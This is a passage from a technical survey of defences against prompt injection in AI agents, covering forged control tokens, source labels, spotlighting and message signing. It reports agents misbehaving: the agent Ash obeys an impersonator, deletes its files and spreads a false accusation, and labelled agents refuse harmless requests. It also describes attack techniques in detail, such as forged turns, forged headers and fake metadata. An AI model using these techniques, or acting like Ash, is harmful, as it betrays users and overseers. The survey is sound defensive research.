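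Yang and colleagues audited 256 tokenizers, drawn from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They put the text of control tokens in a user message, alone, inside sentences and in several Unicode variants, and checked whether the tokenizer produced a reserved ID. By default, all 256 did. With the flag on, 56.6% still did, including 84.7% of Qwen's and 72.2% of DeepSeek's, but none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's. In the audit, 99.6% of the tokenizers also produced reserved IDs through the library's own function for applying chat templates, which Willison had hoped would deal with the problem.

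Zhan and colleagues ran a separate census and got a similar result. Among the 400 most downloaded chat models they found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, and in 33 of them, covering 255 models, the flag missed at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could reach. In the mail assistant example, the stranger needs the marker that closes a tool result to make the email seem to end, and the flag often misses that marker. A forged block made only of such markers was a weaker attack than a forged system message, but it still gained 9 to 20 points from having real control tokens.

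Bypassing the table by hand is also risky. Zhan and colleagues found that calling the subword model directly skips some text preparation, so leading spaces disappear and an emoji comes back as nothing. The error is easy to miss because plain control-token strings still come out correctly.

### How nameless tokenization works

Yang and colleagues propose to take the written form away from control tokens, so that they have an ID and a vector but no name that text could spell. Their procedure changes only the software that builds the context:

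1. Copy the tokenizer, empty the copy's table of added tokens, and remove the step that inserts sentence markers automatically. The copy keeps the same vocabulary and subword model, but has no route from a string to a control token. It becomes the content encoder.
2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message would go.
3. Find every control token that the template itself wrote, and put its reserved ID there directly.
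4. Put the messages back, and pass everything between two control tokens through the content encoder in one run, so that ordinary text breaks into the same tokens as before.

In the mail example, the harness writes the IDs that open and close the tool result at step 3, before the email enters the prompt. The email goes in at step 4 through an encoder that can't produce those IDs, so nobody has to keep a list of forbidden strings. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered spellings of control tokens. By default, 27.3% produced a reserved ID, compared with 5.1% with the flag on and none under nameless tokenization. On prompts without an attack, nameless tokenization always produced the same token sequence as standard tokenization.

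The construction assumes that the table is the only source of reserved IDs. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, point out that five of Kimi-K2's tool markers are in the base vocabulary, where the subword model can produce them. For such cases, they wrote a version that excludes those IDs and picks the shortest remaining encoding.

*Control Tokens*, a Mistral AI documentation page, describes an older version of the idea, in which Mistral's software inserts tokens that exist only as IDs around the encoded messages. Yet in Yang and colleagues' tests, the standard tokenizer for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B turned typed markers into control tokens. Whether markers can be forged therefore depends on the code that encodes the messages, and a model can lose this protection when someone else packages its tokenizer. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, list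 a feature called input marking as protection against the same attack.

### Effects on forged messages

Yang and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models. Each model had to classify or answer questions about a text in the user message, and the text contained a command to print a fixed string instead. The command was always the same, and only the delimiter in front of it changed:

| What precedes the command | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
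|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Forged tool results lost most of their effectiveness on average, but the average covers only the two models whose templates have a tool role. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, where the attack's success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. The attack rarely worked on the other model, Ministral, even before the change.

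Forged user turns kept almost all of their effect. Misspelled markers worked just as well, so most of the effect came from text that looked like a message boundary, regardless of the underlying tokens.

Preventing attackers from using real control tokens can make forged system turns more effective. Success rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and also rose on Gemma and Ministral, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. With real control tokens, the attacker's command sits in a system turn that has already closed, followed by a new, empty user turn. Without them, the whole block becomes text inside the user's current message, where some models follow it more readily.

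### One defensive sentence

All of those results came from models with a bare task instruction. Yang and colleagues repeated most of the tests after adding to the system message that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instruction inside it. The effect varied enormously:

| Model | Command alone | Misspelled markers | Forged user turn, standard | Forged user turn, nameless |
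|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the sentence stopped nearly every plain command but did not stop forged turns. Presumably the sentence applied only to the user message, and the control tokens marked the end of that message. Nameless tokenization cut the success rate of those forgeries by half on Llama and by three quarters on Ministral. On Qwen3.8-27B, it cut the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%. Neither the sentence nor nameless tokenization made a useful difference on gpt-oss-20b.

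In most rows, nameless tokenization reduces the effect of a forged turn only to about that of one with misspelled markers. This is expected, because the tokenization turns the real marker into another string that only looks like a boundary.

These figures help explain why the two research groups seem to disagree about how much control tokens matter. For Llama-3.1-8B, the control token made a difference of 58 points in Zhan and colleagues' tests but only 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' tests with the bare instruction. With that instruction, the model obeyed forged turns almost every time with or without the control token, so the token could make little difference. With the defensive sentence in place, it made a difference of 48 points. I would trust the larger figures more for agents whose developers have already tried to defend them, though Yang and colleagues tested only one defensive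 sentence, on simple text tasks without an agent.

Training a model to keep instructions and data apart can make the tokenizer matter less. Yang and colleagues tested their method, nameless tokenization, on three released versions of one model. The version without such training obeyed forged system turns 98.0% of the time, and nameless tokenization cut this to 66.6%. A version trained with ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the model, obeyed almost no forgeries with either tokenizer, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower. The third version used a milder method that labels segments of the input. Nameless tokenization reduced how often it obeyed forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0%, but increased how often it obeyed forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%.

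### Stripping, masking and escaping

Many developers filter the text instead of changing the tokenizer. A filter can strip control-token strings out of a message, mask them with a placeholder, or escape them by substituting similar-looking characters. Stripping did nothing to stop forged tool results, which still succeeded 34.0% of the time, compared with 7.4% under nameless tokenization. It worked better than nameless tokenization against forged user turns, because it also removes the text that looks like a message boundary. Forged user turns succeeded 74.6% of the time on average with stripping, compared with 92.8% with nameless tokenization. On Ministral with the defensive sentence, the rates were 0.7% and 23.3%.

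An attacker can remove this advantage by misspelling the markers. Misspelled markers passed through all three filters and succeeded 93.0% of the time with the bare instruction. Chang and colleagues got a similar result on agents. When they randomly altered 10% of the characters in their templates, the attacks were still more effective than plain-text injections on all three models they tried.

Filters also damage legitimate text that contains such strings, like a chat log or documentation about templates. To measure this damage, Yang and colleagues built a "delimiter fidelity" probe with 200 items. In each item, the model receives a block of text containing its own control-token strings and has to copy the block, name the first delimiter, count the delimiters or replace them with a given word.

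| Treatment of the text | Correct on the probe | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 89.1% |
| Strip | 2.2% | 89.1% |
| Mask | 23.0% | 89.0% |
| Escape | 24.1% | 88.6% |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9% | 88.9% |

The untreated score is low partly because copying a control token may end the model's turn. Masking and escaping did slightly better than nameless tokenization at replacing delimiters, but much worse at copying them.

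The probe shows that filters destroy this kind of content, but it doesn't show that agents often encounter it. Zhan and colleagues ran their encoder over 545 ordinary tool outputs from *AgentDojo* and found no control-token strings to re-encode. Stripping these strings would probably do little harm to the mail assistant, but a coding agent that works on chat software might need them every day.

### Escaping in prompt templates

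An application usually pastes untrusted text into a prompt template before the tokenizer runs, and the template software may alter the text. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, the default format for prompt templates in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Handlebars HTML-escapes text inserted into a slot written with double braces, replacing angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters with codes, but inserts the text unchanged if the slot has triple braces.

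HTML escaping exists to protect web pages, and it protects prompts only by coincidence. Role markers built from angle brackets don't survive it. Square brackets, Markdown headings and plain labels that end in a colon pass through untouched. Rashidi tested seven styles of marker on four closed models. GPT-4o mini showed the pattern most clearly:

| Style of forged marker | Raw slot | Escaped slot |
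|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (angle brackets) | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags (angle brackets) | 94% | 75% |
| Labels ending in a colon | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | 88% | 88% |
| None, command alone | 88% | 90% |

An attacker facing the escaped slot could switch to colons or leave out the markers altogether. The choice of model mattered far more than the kind of slot. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini obeyed over 90% of the commands in either kind, while Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none.

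Rashidi sent each prompt to the provider as a single user message, so the forged markers arrived as ordinary text. On a self-hosted model that parses markers inside messages, the braces would matter more, because escaping would also stop angle-bracket markers from becoming control tokens. It wouldn't stop the square-bracket markers that Mistral's models use. Escaping suited to the model's own template would cover those too, but it is safer to tokenize the messages and the template separately. Once an application has joined them into one string, the tokenizer can't distinguish the template's markers from forged ones.

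### What the guarantee covers

Forged templates can still work on closed models, where an attacker probably has no access to control tokens. Chang and colleagues didn't know the templates of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they wrapped their commands in the templates of open-weight models. In *AgentDojo*, the gpt-oss template raised attack success on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Attack success on Gemini barely changed. Chang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the closed templates resemble the open ones. The results may also mean that almost any text shaped like a chat transcript helps an attacker, which would fit Edelman and colleagues' results with GPT-5.4.

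These results are consistent with the large gaps on Llama and GLM. A forged boundary contains two signals, a control token and a familiar appearance, and models differ in how strongly they respond to each. A tokenizer can stop attackers from inserting the control token. Attackers can still imitate the boundary's appearance, use ordinary tokens with vectors similar to the control token's, or write commands that rely on persuasion alone.

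The guarantee covers only the step from text to token IDs. Whatever the sender types, every token of the email will lie between the control tokens that the harness wrote to open and close the tool result. The guarantee fails if the system accepts token IDs from a caller, or if another program rebuilds the prompt as one string. Customers of a hosted model can't check whether it holds and have to rely on the provider.

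Within those limits, preventing forged boundaries keeps the role labels accurate, which other defences depend on. If an email could contain a control token, even a model that identified the speaker only by the last control token would obey the stranger who sent it.

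## Does labelling text by its source help?

Control tokens mark where a stranger's email starts and ends, but a model may still mistake a line inside it for the user's request. Many developers therefore add plain-text labels to show the model where a passage came from. Labels require no access to the model's weights or tokenizer, so customers of a hosted model can use them too. They worked well in early tests, but much less well against text that attackers had designed to defeat them.

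### Five ways to label an email

A label usually consists of a change to the text and an instruction that explains the change. Suppose the stranger's email begins "Lovely to meet you". The harness could label it in any of these ways:

| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Written warning | The email unchanged, plus a rule that emails are untrusted and the model must not follow instructions in them |
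| Repeated request | The email, followed by the user's request for a summary a second time |
| Delimiting | q7#V2 Lovely to meet you q7#V2, plus a rule against obeying anything between the two strings |
| Marking | Lovely^to^meet^you, plus a note that this character runs through all outside text |
| Encoding | TG92ZWx5IHRvIG1lZXQgeW91, plus a note that all outside text is in base64 |

Repeating the request is also called the sandwich defence, because the untrusted text sits between two copies of the instruction, as in *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) and other studies. Delimiting, marking and encoding are the three forms of spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft introduced in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiters show only where the email starts and ends, while marking and encoding change the text throughout, so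 every part of it shows its source. Base64 is a standard way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and capable models can read it directly.

Hines and colleagues assume that the attacker has seen the system prompt and can therefore type the closing string of a fixed delimiter and put a fake request after it. For this reason, they advise against using delimiters in practice. For marking, they suggest generating a new random string for every call, and a harness could do the same with delimiters. If the string has *k* characters from a set of *N*, a single guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*ᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Randomising the string stops the attacker from copying it, but the model still has to distinguish an imitation from the real string. Models often fail at this, as they did with the misspelled control tokens in Yang and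 colleagues' tests.

Attackers can also get around the other two forms if they are poorly designed. If the harness marks an email by replacing its spaces, an attacker can write a command without spaces, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting marks at random points between tokens. A simple letter-substitution code is unsafe because an attacker can write gibberish that the code turns into a plain command. They prefer base64 because they think attackers can't control its output.

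### Spotlighting in 2024

Hines and colleagues tested these labels on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a command to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the command in roughly half or more of its summaries. A written warning made almost no difference, delimiters roughly halved the rate, marking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. In question answering with marking, attacks still succeeded 8.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. They recommended marking as a minimum and encoding for the most capable models.

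None of the attacks were adapted to spotlighting. The strict count also suited summarisers better than agents, because it counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the summary. It would miss an attack that made a mail assistant forward an invoice as well as write a good summary. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser count that included any sign of the attack's influence.

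They also said that they didn't understand why spotlighting worked. Google's tests suggest one explanation. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the harness inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. Further experiments showed that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger text. The special token may therefore have helped more by disrupting the attacker's text than by labelling its source, in which case an attacker only needs to find wording that still works after the disruption.

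### Attacks designed against the label

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting and repeated requests on *AgentDojo*. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then searched for stronger attacks by having a language model repeatedly propose changes and keeping the most promising versions. This raised attack success above 95% against both defences. In a public competition, people found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against repeated requests.

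One attack found by the search presented the malicious action as a credential check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the check is presented as a step in carrying out that request. Correctly labelling the source may not help either, since people routinely follow practical directions from outside documents.

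Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as putting delimiters around trusted text, but Hines and colleagues labelled the untrusted text and had already advised against delimiters. The 95% figure for spotlighting is therefore weak evidence of how well random marking or encoding would hold up. For written warnings and repeated requests, *FATH* (2024) had already found that attacks adapted to each defence did much better than standard ones.

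Written instructions can still stop some adaptive attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a Claude Opus model attacked three defending models over several turns. Attack success fell from 40.7% to 25.9% after one added paragraph told the defenders to prefer the main task over later text that contradicted it. In two scenarios that relied on fabricated authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero. In a scenario about leaking a secret from the session, successes stayed at 18 out of 45. The paragraph told the models which source to prefer, so it presumably helped most against attacks that relied on a false claim to authority.

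### The Envelope Layer experiments

In the mail example, the label would go on the result of a tool call. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) instead tested labels on messages that one agent sends to another over A2A, a standard protocol for such messages. The attacking agent first asked the target to write and install a small tool, then asked it to run the tool. The tool would fetch the attacker's commands and send back a decoy file.

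Han tested three agent programs (hermes-agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models: MiniMax-M3, deepseek-v4-pro, glm-5.3, kimi-k2.7-code and qwen3.8-max. No Claude model was tested, even in Claude Code. The weak label was one line stating that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label identified the sender as a remote agent, called the message untrusted, and told the model not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. A matching rule went into the system prompt. In half the runs, the attacker added a one-line header claiming that the message came directly from the user.

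The table shows how often the model did not refuse, even if the harness later blocked the attack. Each figure comes from 100 runs:

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged header | Strong label, forged header |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| hermes-agent | not tested | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

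On Claude Code, one forged line removed the strong label's advantage over the weak one. On OpenClaw, the strong label remained effective, and the small drop under forgery could be chance. The results also depended on the model. With the strong label, the forged header raised compliance from 10% to 40% on deepseek-v4-pro and from 62% to 95% on kimi-k2.7-code, but only from 0% to 10% on glm-5.3 and qwen3.8-max. Han can't determine why the programs differed, because they also had different prompts, permissions and memory systems.

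The size of the improvement over no label is uncertain because Han ran the unlabelled tests on different days. In a smaller comparison within a single day, the weak label reduced compliance by 10 points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, but with 30 runs per group, neither difference was statistically significant. That comparison did not include the strong label. Only the forged line of the attack varied, so a determined attacker might do better.

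Memory affected the results more than the labels did. In four combinations using deepseek-v4-pro, with no relevant memory, the model complied in 40% of runs. A stored note saying the agent had carried out the same request before raised this to 81%, and a note saying it had refused lowered it to 6%. The notes had no source label.

Han's follow-up, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), studied a different attack, in which an ordinary user request triggers a malicious tool that is already installed. This goes beyond the usual threat model for injection, but it let Han compare the wording of labels. An instruction to inspect the tool's code mattered far more than attention to its source. On Claude Code with three models, the attack succeeded at least partly in 10.0% of runs when the label included an instruction to inspect the code and refuse if the model couldn't. The rate was 86.7% with a shorter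 label that covered only the tool's provenance, and 96.7% with filler text as long as the full label.

### When the attacker writes the label

Attackers can also imitate labels. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, tested documents containing text that resembled trusted metadata, such as "source status: verified" or "official internal note". The documents contained no commands and reached the models through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Each document contained a dummy credential, and the model had a system-side instruction not to reveal exact values.

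When the user pressed for an exact copy, the false labels raised disclosure from 0.5% to 28.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 53.0% to 91.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a low setting, an "official" label raised it from 0% to 10.5%. GPT-5.5's disclosure rate hardly changed, averaging 1.2% across the false labels in a related test. The effect depended on the task as well as the model, since requests for a summary or diagnosis often produced safe answers. In the mail example, the stranger could add a line that looks like metadata and marks the email as verified by the accounts department, without asking the assistant to do anything.

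False labels matter less when an agent can check them. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), attackers tried to make agents abandon legitimate tasks by sending false warnings. With truthful source tags, agents running on deepseek-v4-pro, gpt-5.4 and gemini-3-flash abandoned 0%, 27% and 0% of tasks, respectively. With forged tags, the rates were 0%, 20% and 7%. In the logs that the researchers inspected, agents compared the warning with an authoritative record. When the attacker could change that record, the rates rose to between 93% and 100%.

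### Claims and proof

Han argues that a label can't prove where a message came from. The model reads both the harness's label and the attacker's forged header as text in the same context, with nothing to authenticate either. Hines and colleagues make a similar point by analogy with early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as voices. Callers learned to imitate the tones to get free calls. Later systems moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models have no obvious equivalent.

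Accurate labels have the same weakness. A harness may have an exact record of where an email came from, but once it adds that record to the context, the model has to weigh it against everything else there. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), Han distinguishes labelling from admission control, which decides who may send text through a channel. Software can enforce admission, for example by checking a signature before the model reads the message.

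One good reply to this argument is that labels make attacks harder even though they prove nothing. For all five models in *The Envelope Layer*, forged messages succeeded no more often against a strong label than ordinary messages did against a weak one. The attacker had to add forgery just to get back to roughly the same success rate. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that this extra effort may be small for someone who can keep trying, but it could still stop a stranger who gets only one attempt.

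The other reply is that training can't teach a model to treat outside text differently if nothing distinguishes that text. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), for example, proposes a model that carries the application's source labels through its internal computations and learns what each label permits.

Both replies support using labels, but not relying on them to authorise actions. In *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), an AI assistant for analysing software read text planted in the programs under study. Labelling that text purely as data reduced unsafe proposals from 35 out of 40 to 15, and a separate software check denied authorisation for all 15.

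### Labelling trusted text instead

A developer can also label the text that the model should obey. The harness might put a secret random string beside the user's request and tell the model to follow only instructions in text marked with that string. An email from a stranger would then have no authority by default, even if the harness failed to recognise it as an email.

When a harness labels only untrusted text, any untrusted text it misses carries no warning. If it labels emails but not saved notes, an attacker's instruction may lose its label when the agent stores it in memory and reads it back. In *The Envelope Layer*, an unlabelled favourable memory raised compliance from 10% to 80% on Claude Code with deepseek-v4-pro, even though the incoming message had a strong label.

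Labels on trusted text have their own weaknesses. The secret string is in the model's context, so if an agent repeats it in a public reply, attackers can use it to forge an order unless the string changes every time. The rule may also block work the user wants. If the user asks the assistant to follow the packing instructions in an email, the assistant may ignore them because they carry no trusted label. With either kind of label, an email can still lead the model to treat a harmful step as necessary to complete the user's request.

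### What labels cost

Written warnings and repeated requests add only a few sentences to the context, but marking adds more. A 2,000-character email in ordinary English is roughly 500 tokens, and a mark every eight characters would add about 250 more, plus extra tokens where the marks split words into smaller pieces. Base64 makes text a third longer in characters, and the increase in tokens is usually larger because the encoded text contains few familiar words.

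Hines and colleagues found that marking the text did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests. The same model performed much worse with encoded text, making decoding mistakes and sometimes inventing content. GPT-4 did about as well with encoded text as with plain text on most tasks. The researchers therefore advised against encoding for weaker models and recommended testing it on each new task.

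For agents, the larger drawback may be refusals. Han also sent harmless requests from another agent, with and without the strong label. On OpenClaw, all 240 runs succeeded, although simple file tasks took 12 to 19 seconds longer with the label. Token use did not change consistently. On Claude Code, when the request was to register a harmless calculator tool, the label reduced success from 95% to 15% on deepseek-v4-pro, mostly because the program's own file protection was triggered, and from 100% to 0% on glm-5.3, which refused every time. MiniMax-M3 still completed every request.

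Those refusals are hard to call mistakes, because the label prohibited following instructions in messages from other agents and the calculator request was such an instruction. A developer who wants an agent to accept some outside requests has to specify which ones, and a general warning about the source can't do that.

In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han found a similar lack of precision when a harmful tool and a harmless one were both available. The inspection label cut use of the harmful tool from 82.2% to 2.2%, but also cut use of the harmless one from 82.8% to 38.3%. Most tasks still succeeded because the agents could use the command line instead. An agent without that alternative would have lost more of its usefulness.

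## How can an agent verify who sent a message?

Instead of relying on the model to judge whether a label names the true source, cryptography lets ordinary software check the claimed source first and discard the message if the check fails. This works well against altered messages and messages sent under another name, but it offers no protection against strangers who write under their own names or trusted senders that an attacker has already hijacked.

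### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. A hash reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who rewrites a message can compute a new hash. A message authentication code, commonly HMAC, prevents this by mixing in a secret key, so that only someone with the key can produce a valid code. The sender and the recipient share the key, so a valid code can't show which of them wrote the message. With a digital signature scheme such as Ed25519, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

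### One message from a coordinator to a worker

Suppose the mail assistant is now a worker that takes tasks from a coordinating agent, and the coordinator asks it to send the March invoice to the accounts department. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authenticating users' messages to agents, specifies most of the fields and checks that this exchange needs. Adapted to two agents, it runs as follows:

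1. The coordinator's model writes the task as text.
2. The coordinator's harness collects the sender's identifier, the session identifier, a hash of the text, the time and a nonce, which is a random value for one-time use. It writes them in a fixed order and format, so that both sides work on identical bytes, and signs the result.
3. The worker's harness rejects the message if its timestamp is more than 300 seconds off.
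4. It recomputes the hash from the text and checks the signature against the coordinator's public key.
5. It looks up the nonce in a shared store and rejects the message if the nonce is already there. Otherwise it records it. The lookup and the recording have to be one operation, or two copies that arrive together could both pass.
6. It checks whether the coordinator may ask for this kind of task.
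7. Only then does it put the text into the worker's context.

The third and fifth steps protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a valid message and sends it again. *aiAuthZ* has a single gateway, but a system with several workers should also include the recipient's name in the signed content. Otherwise, an attacker could redirect a task to a worker that has never seen the task's nonce.

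The sixth step is separate because a genuine sender may still lack the authority to make a request. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes the rights to deliver a message, to authorise an action and to carry it out. In its reimbursement example, an agent may be allowed to pass on an approval but not to sign it or trigger the payment. Similarly, the harness might let the coordinator ask the mail worker to email colleagues but not outside addresses.

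The harness has to hold the private key, because a model that could read the key could also leak it. Some systems use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side presents a certificate. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection ends at each hop, so an intermediary between the two agents could still alter the message. A signature stays with the message through relays, queues and logs. Where managing keys is too much work, *MIRROR* (2026) proposes comparing copies of a message's hash sent by several routes. This catches a dishonest intermediary only if the routes are independent, and it gives no protection against a compromised agent. In *MIRROR*'s evaluation, as cited by Chen and colleagues, a language model acting as the checker used 35 times as many tokens and blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs.

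### Impersonating the owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) showed what can happen when an agent relies on a displayed name. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, one of the programs in Han's tests, and gave them email accounts, lasting memory, command-line access and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Because the study was designed to find failures, it shows that an attack can work but doesn't estimate how often.

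One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner. The researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name doesn't change the Discord user ID, and Ash spotted the mismatch. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner. It complied with requests to shut down, delete its memory and configuration files, and reassign administrative access.

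After the two weeks, another researcher used the same method to report a false emergency about a named man. Within minutes, Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and to recipients outside it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the harness to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, since the comparison requires no judgement. In *aiAuthZ*, the first verified message ties a session to one user, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Either check would work in a new channel as well as an old one.

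### Stored memory and rebuilt history

Another attack exploited Ash's memory. A researcher persuaded the agent to co-write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. The text was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. One holiday required Ash to get other agents to shut down, and Ash tried to do this by sending a manipulative email. After the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. It also shared the link with other agents unprompted.

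A signature on the memory file wouldn't have helped, because the link in it never changed. A hash of the page, stored with the link, would have revealed the edits. *aiAuthZ* claims that its session binding defeats this attack too, since text in a document can't confer authority. That seems right when the attacker also makes the request. But if the real owner had asked Ash to follow the day's rules, the request would have passed every check.

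Altering the conversation history is an even more direct way to spoof messages. Some applications rebuild the history for each request from a saved file or from data that the user's browser sends. Anyone who can change that data can add whole messages in any role. The harness then wraps the added messages in real control tokens, so an unforgeable boundary does not prevent this attack.

Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, a documentation page for an agent toolkit, explains that the Python version of an agent runs a tool immediately, without calling the model, if an application passes in structured messages instead of a plain string and the last message contains a tool call. Whoever wrote that message chooses both the tool and its arguments. Labelling messages or training the model could not prevent this, because the model never receives the request.

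Strands Agents advises developers to load only history that their own application produced, from storage that only it can write to. If a Python application must accept history from elsewhere, it should strip tool calls from the end until the last message has none, because deleting one message can expose another tool call beneath it. This prevents the agent from directly running a forged tool call at the end of the history, but forged tool results and injected text earlier in the history still reach the model. An application could also attach an authentication code to the history it saves, but it would then need a way to detect when an attacker restores an older copy with a valid code.

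### Agent cards, tool descriptions and current standards

In A2A, the messaging standard that Han used to test labels, each agent publishes a card listing its address, its abilities and the credentials it requires. AG2's *Card Signing*, a page from the makers of a multi-agent framework, explains that a forged card could redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or list abilities that the agent lacks.

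According to Chen and colleagues, the A2A specification lets developers sign cards but defines no integrity fields for messages. It relies on the connection to identify the sender. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary, quotes version 1.0 as requiring servers to authenticate every incoming request. The credentials are in the HTTP headers, outside the message, so an agent that forwards the text to another agent doesn't automatically forward them too.

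Products support card signing but don't require it. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes signing and verification functions in two A2A toolkits. In AG2, signing and verification are both optional, and a developer can turn on one without the other. AWS requires a card from every A2A server on its AgentCore service and adds a session header to keep sessions apart, but that header doesn't prove who wrote a message. A valid card signature shows only who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the agent is safe, as the vendor article *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) notes.

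Tool descriptions raise the same problem. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the model reads each tool's description to decide how to use it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) cites threat studies that list poisoned tools and impersonated servers among MCP's risks. A signature could show that a description hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, but the publisher may be the attacker. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) to sign a record of each MCP tool call. The record covers the tool, its scope and its routing, but not whether the call matches what the user wanted.

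### Authenticated prompts in A2AS

The A2AS framework aims to secure agents the way HTTPS secures web traffic. Its authenticated prompts feature puts a short code in the tag around each user message and tool result. Software computes the code from details such as the message's origin and content. The software can then log messages with valid codes and reject messages whose codes don't match.

Neelou and colleagues compare this to signing requests with HMAC, but they call the codes "integrity hashes" and don't specify a secret key. Without a key, an attacker who knew how the codes were computed could produce a valid one for a forged message. The software also has to check the codes, since a model can't reliably compute a cryptographic hash.

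In the A2AS mail example, a tool result containing a malicious email carries a code like any other, because the mail tool really did return that email. The code therefore doesn't expose the attack, and the model catches it by following separate written instructions to distrust tool results. The 2025 A2AS document specifies authenticated prompts but includes no measurements of them, and it leaves benchmarks to future work.

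### Recording what a person authorised

When a task passes through several agents, the last one may know which agent sent the task but not whether any person approved it. *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token that travels with the task. The token identifies the person who approved the task and records its purpose, the permitted data and, optionally, the permitted tools and the maximum number of hand-offs. It belongs to one session and expires after 24 hours by default. The issuer signs all this to produce a root signature σ₀.

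Each agent that receives the task adds an entry, or hop, with its name, the time and a summary of what it will do. The signature for hop *n* is

σₙ = Sign(σ₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ)

where the earlier hops *h*₁ to *h*ₙ₋₁ include their own signatures. If someone alters or removes an earlier hop, the later signatures no longer match. A recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, the hop signatures, the number of hops and the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the current time and the session identifier, so it can do this offline.

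In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a valid hop shows that the issuer recorded it, not that the named agent produced it. The token also doesn't enforce its own limits. If the user authorised a summary and the agent forwards an invoice, other software has to detect the mismatch. A prompt-injected agent can add a valid hop with a misleading summary, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol can't detect this.

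HDP has a published draft specification and working code, but Dalugoda reports no tests against attacks. Few products do anything similar. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Dalugoda cites, found cryptographic request signing in only one of 30 deployed agents, ChatGPT Agent.

### Provenance gates for delayed attacks

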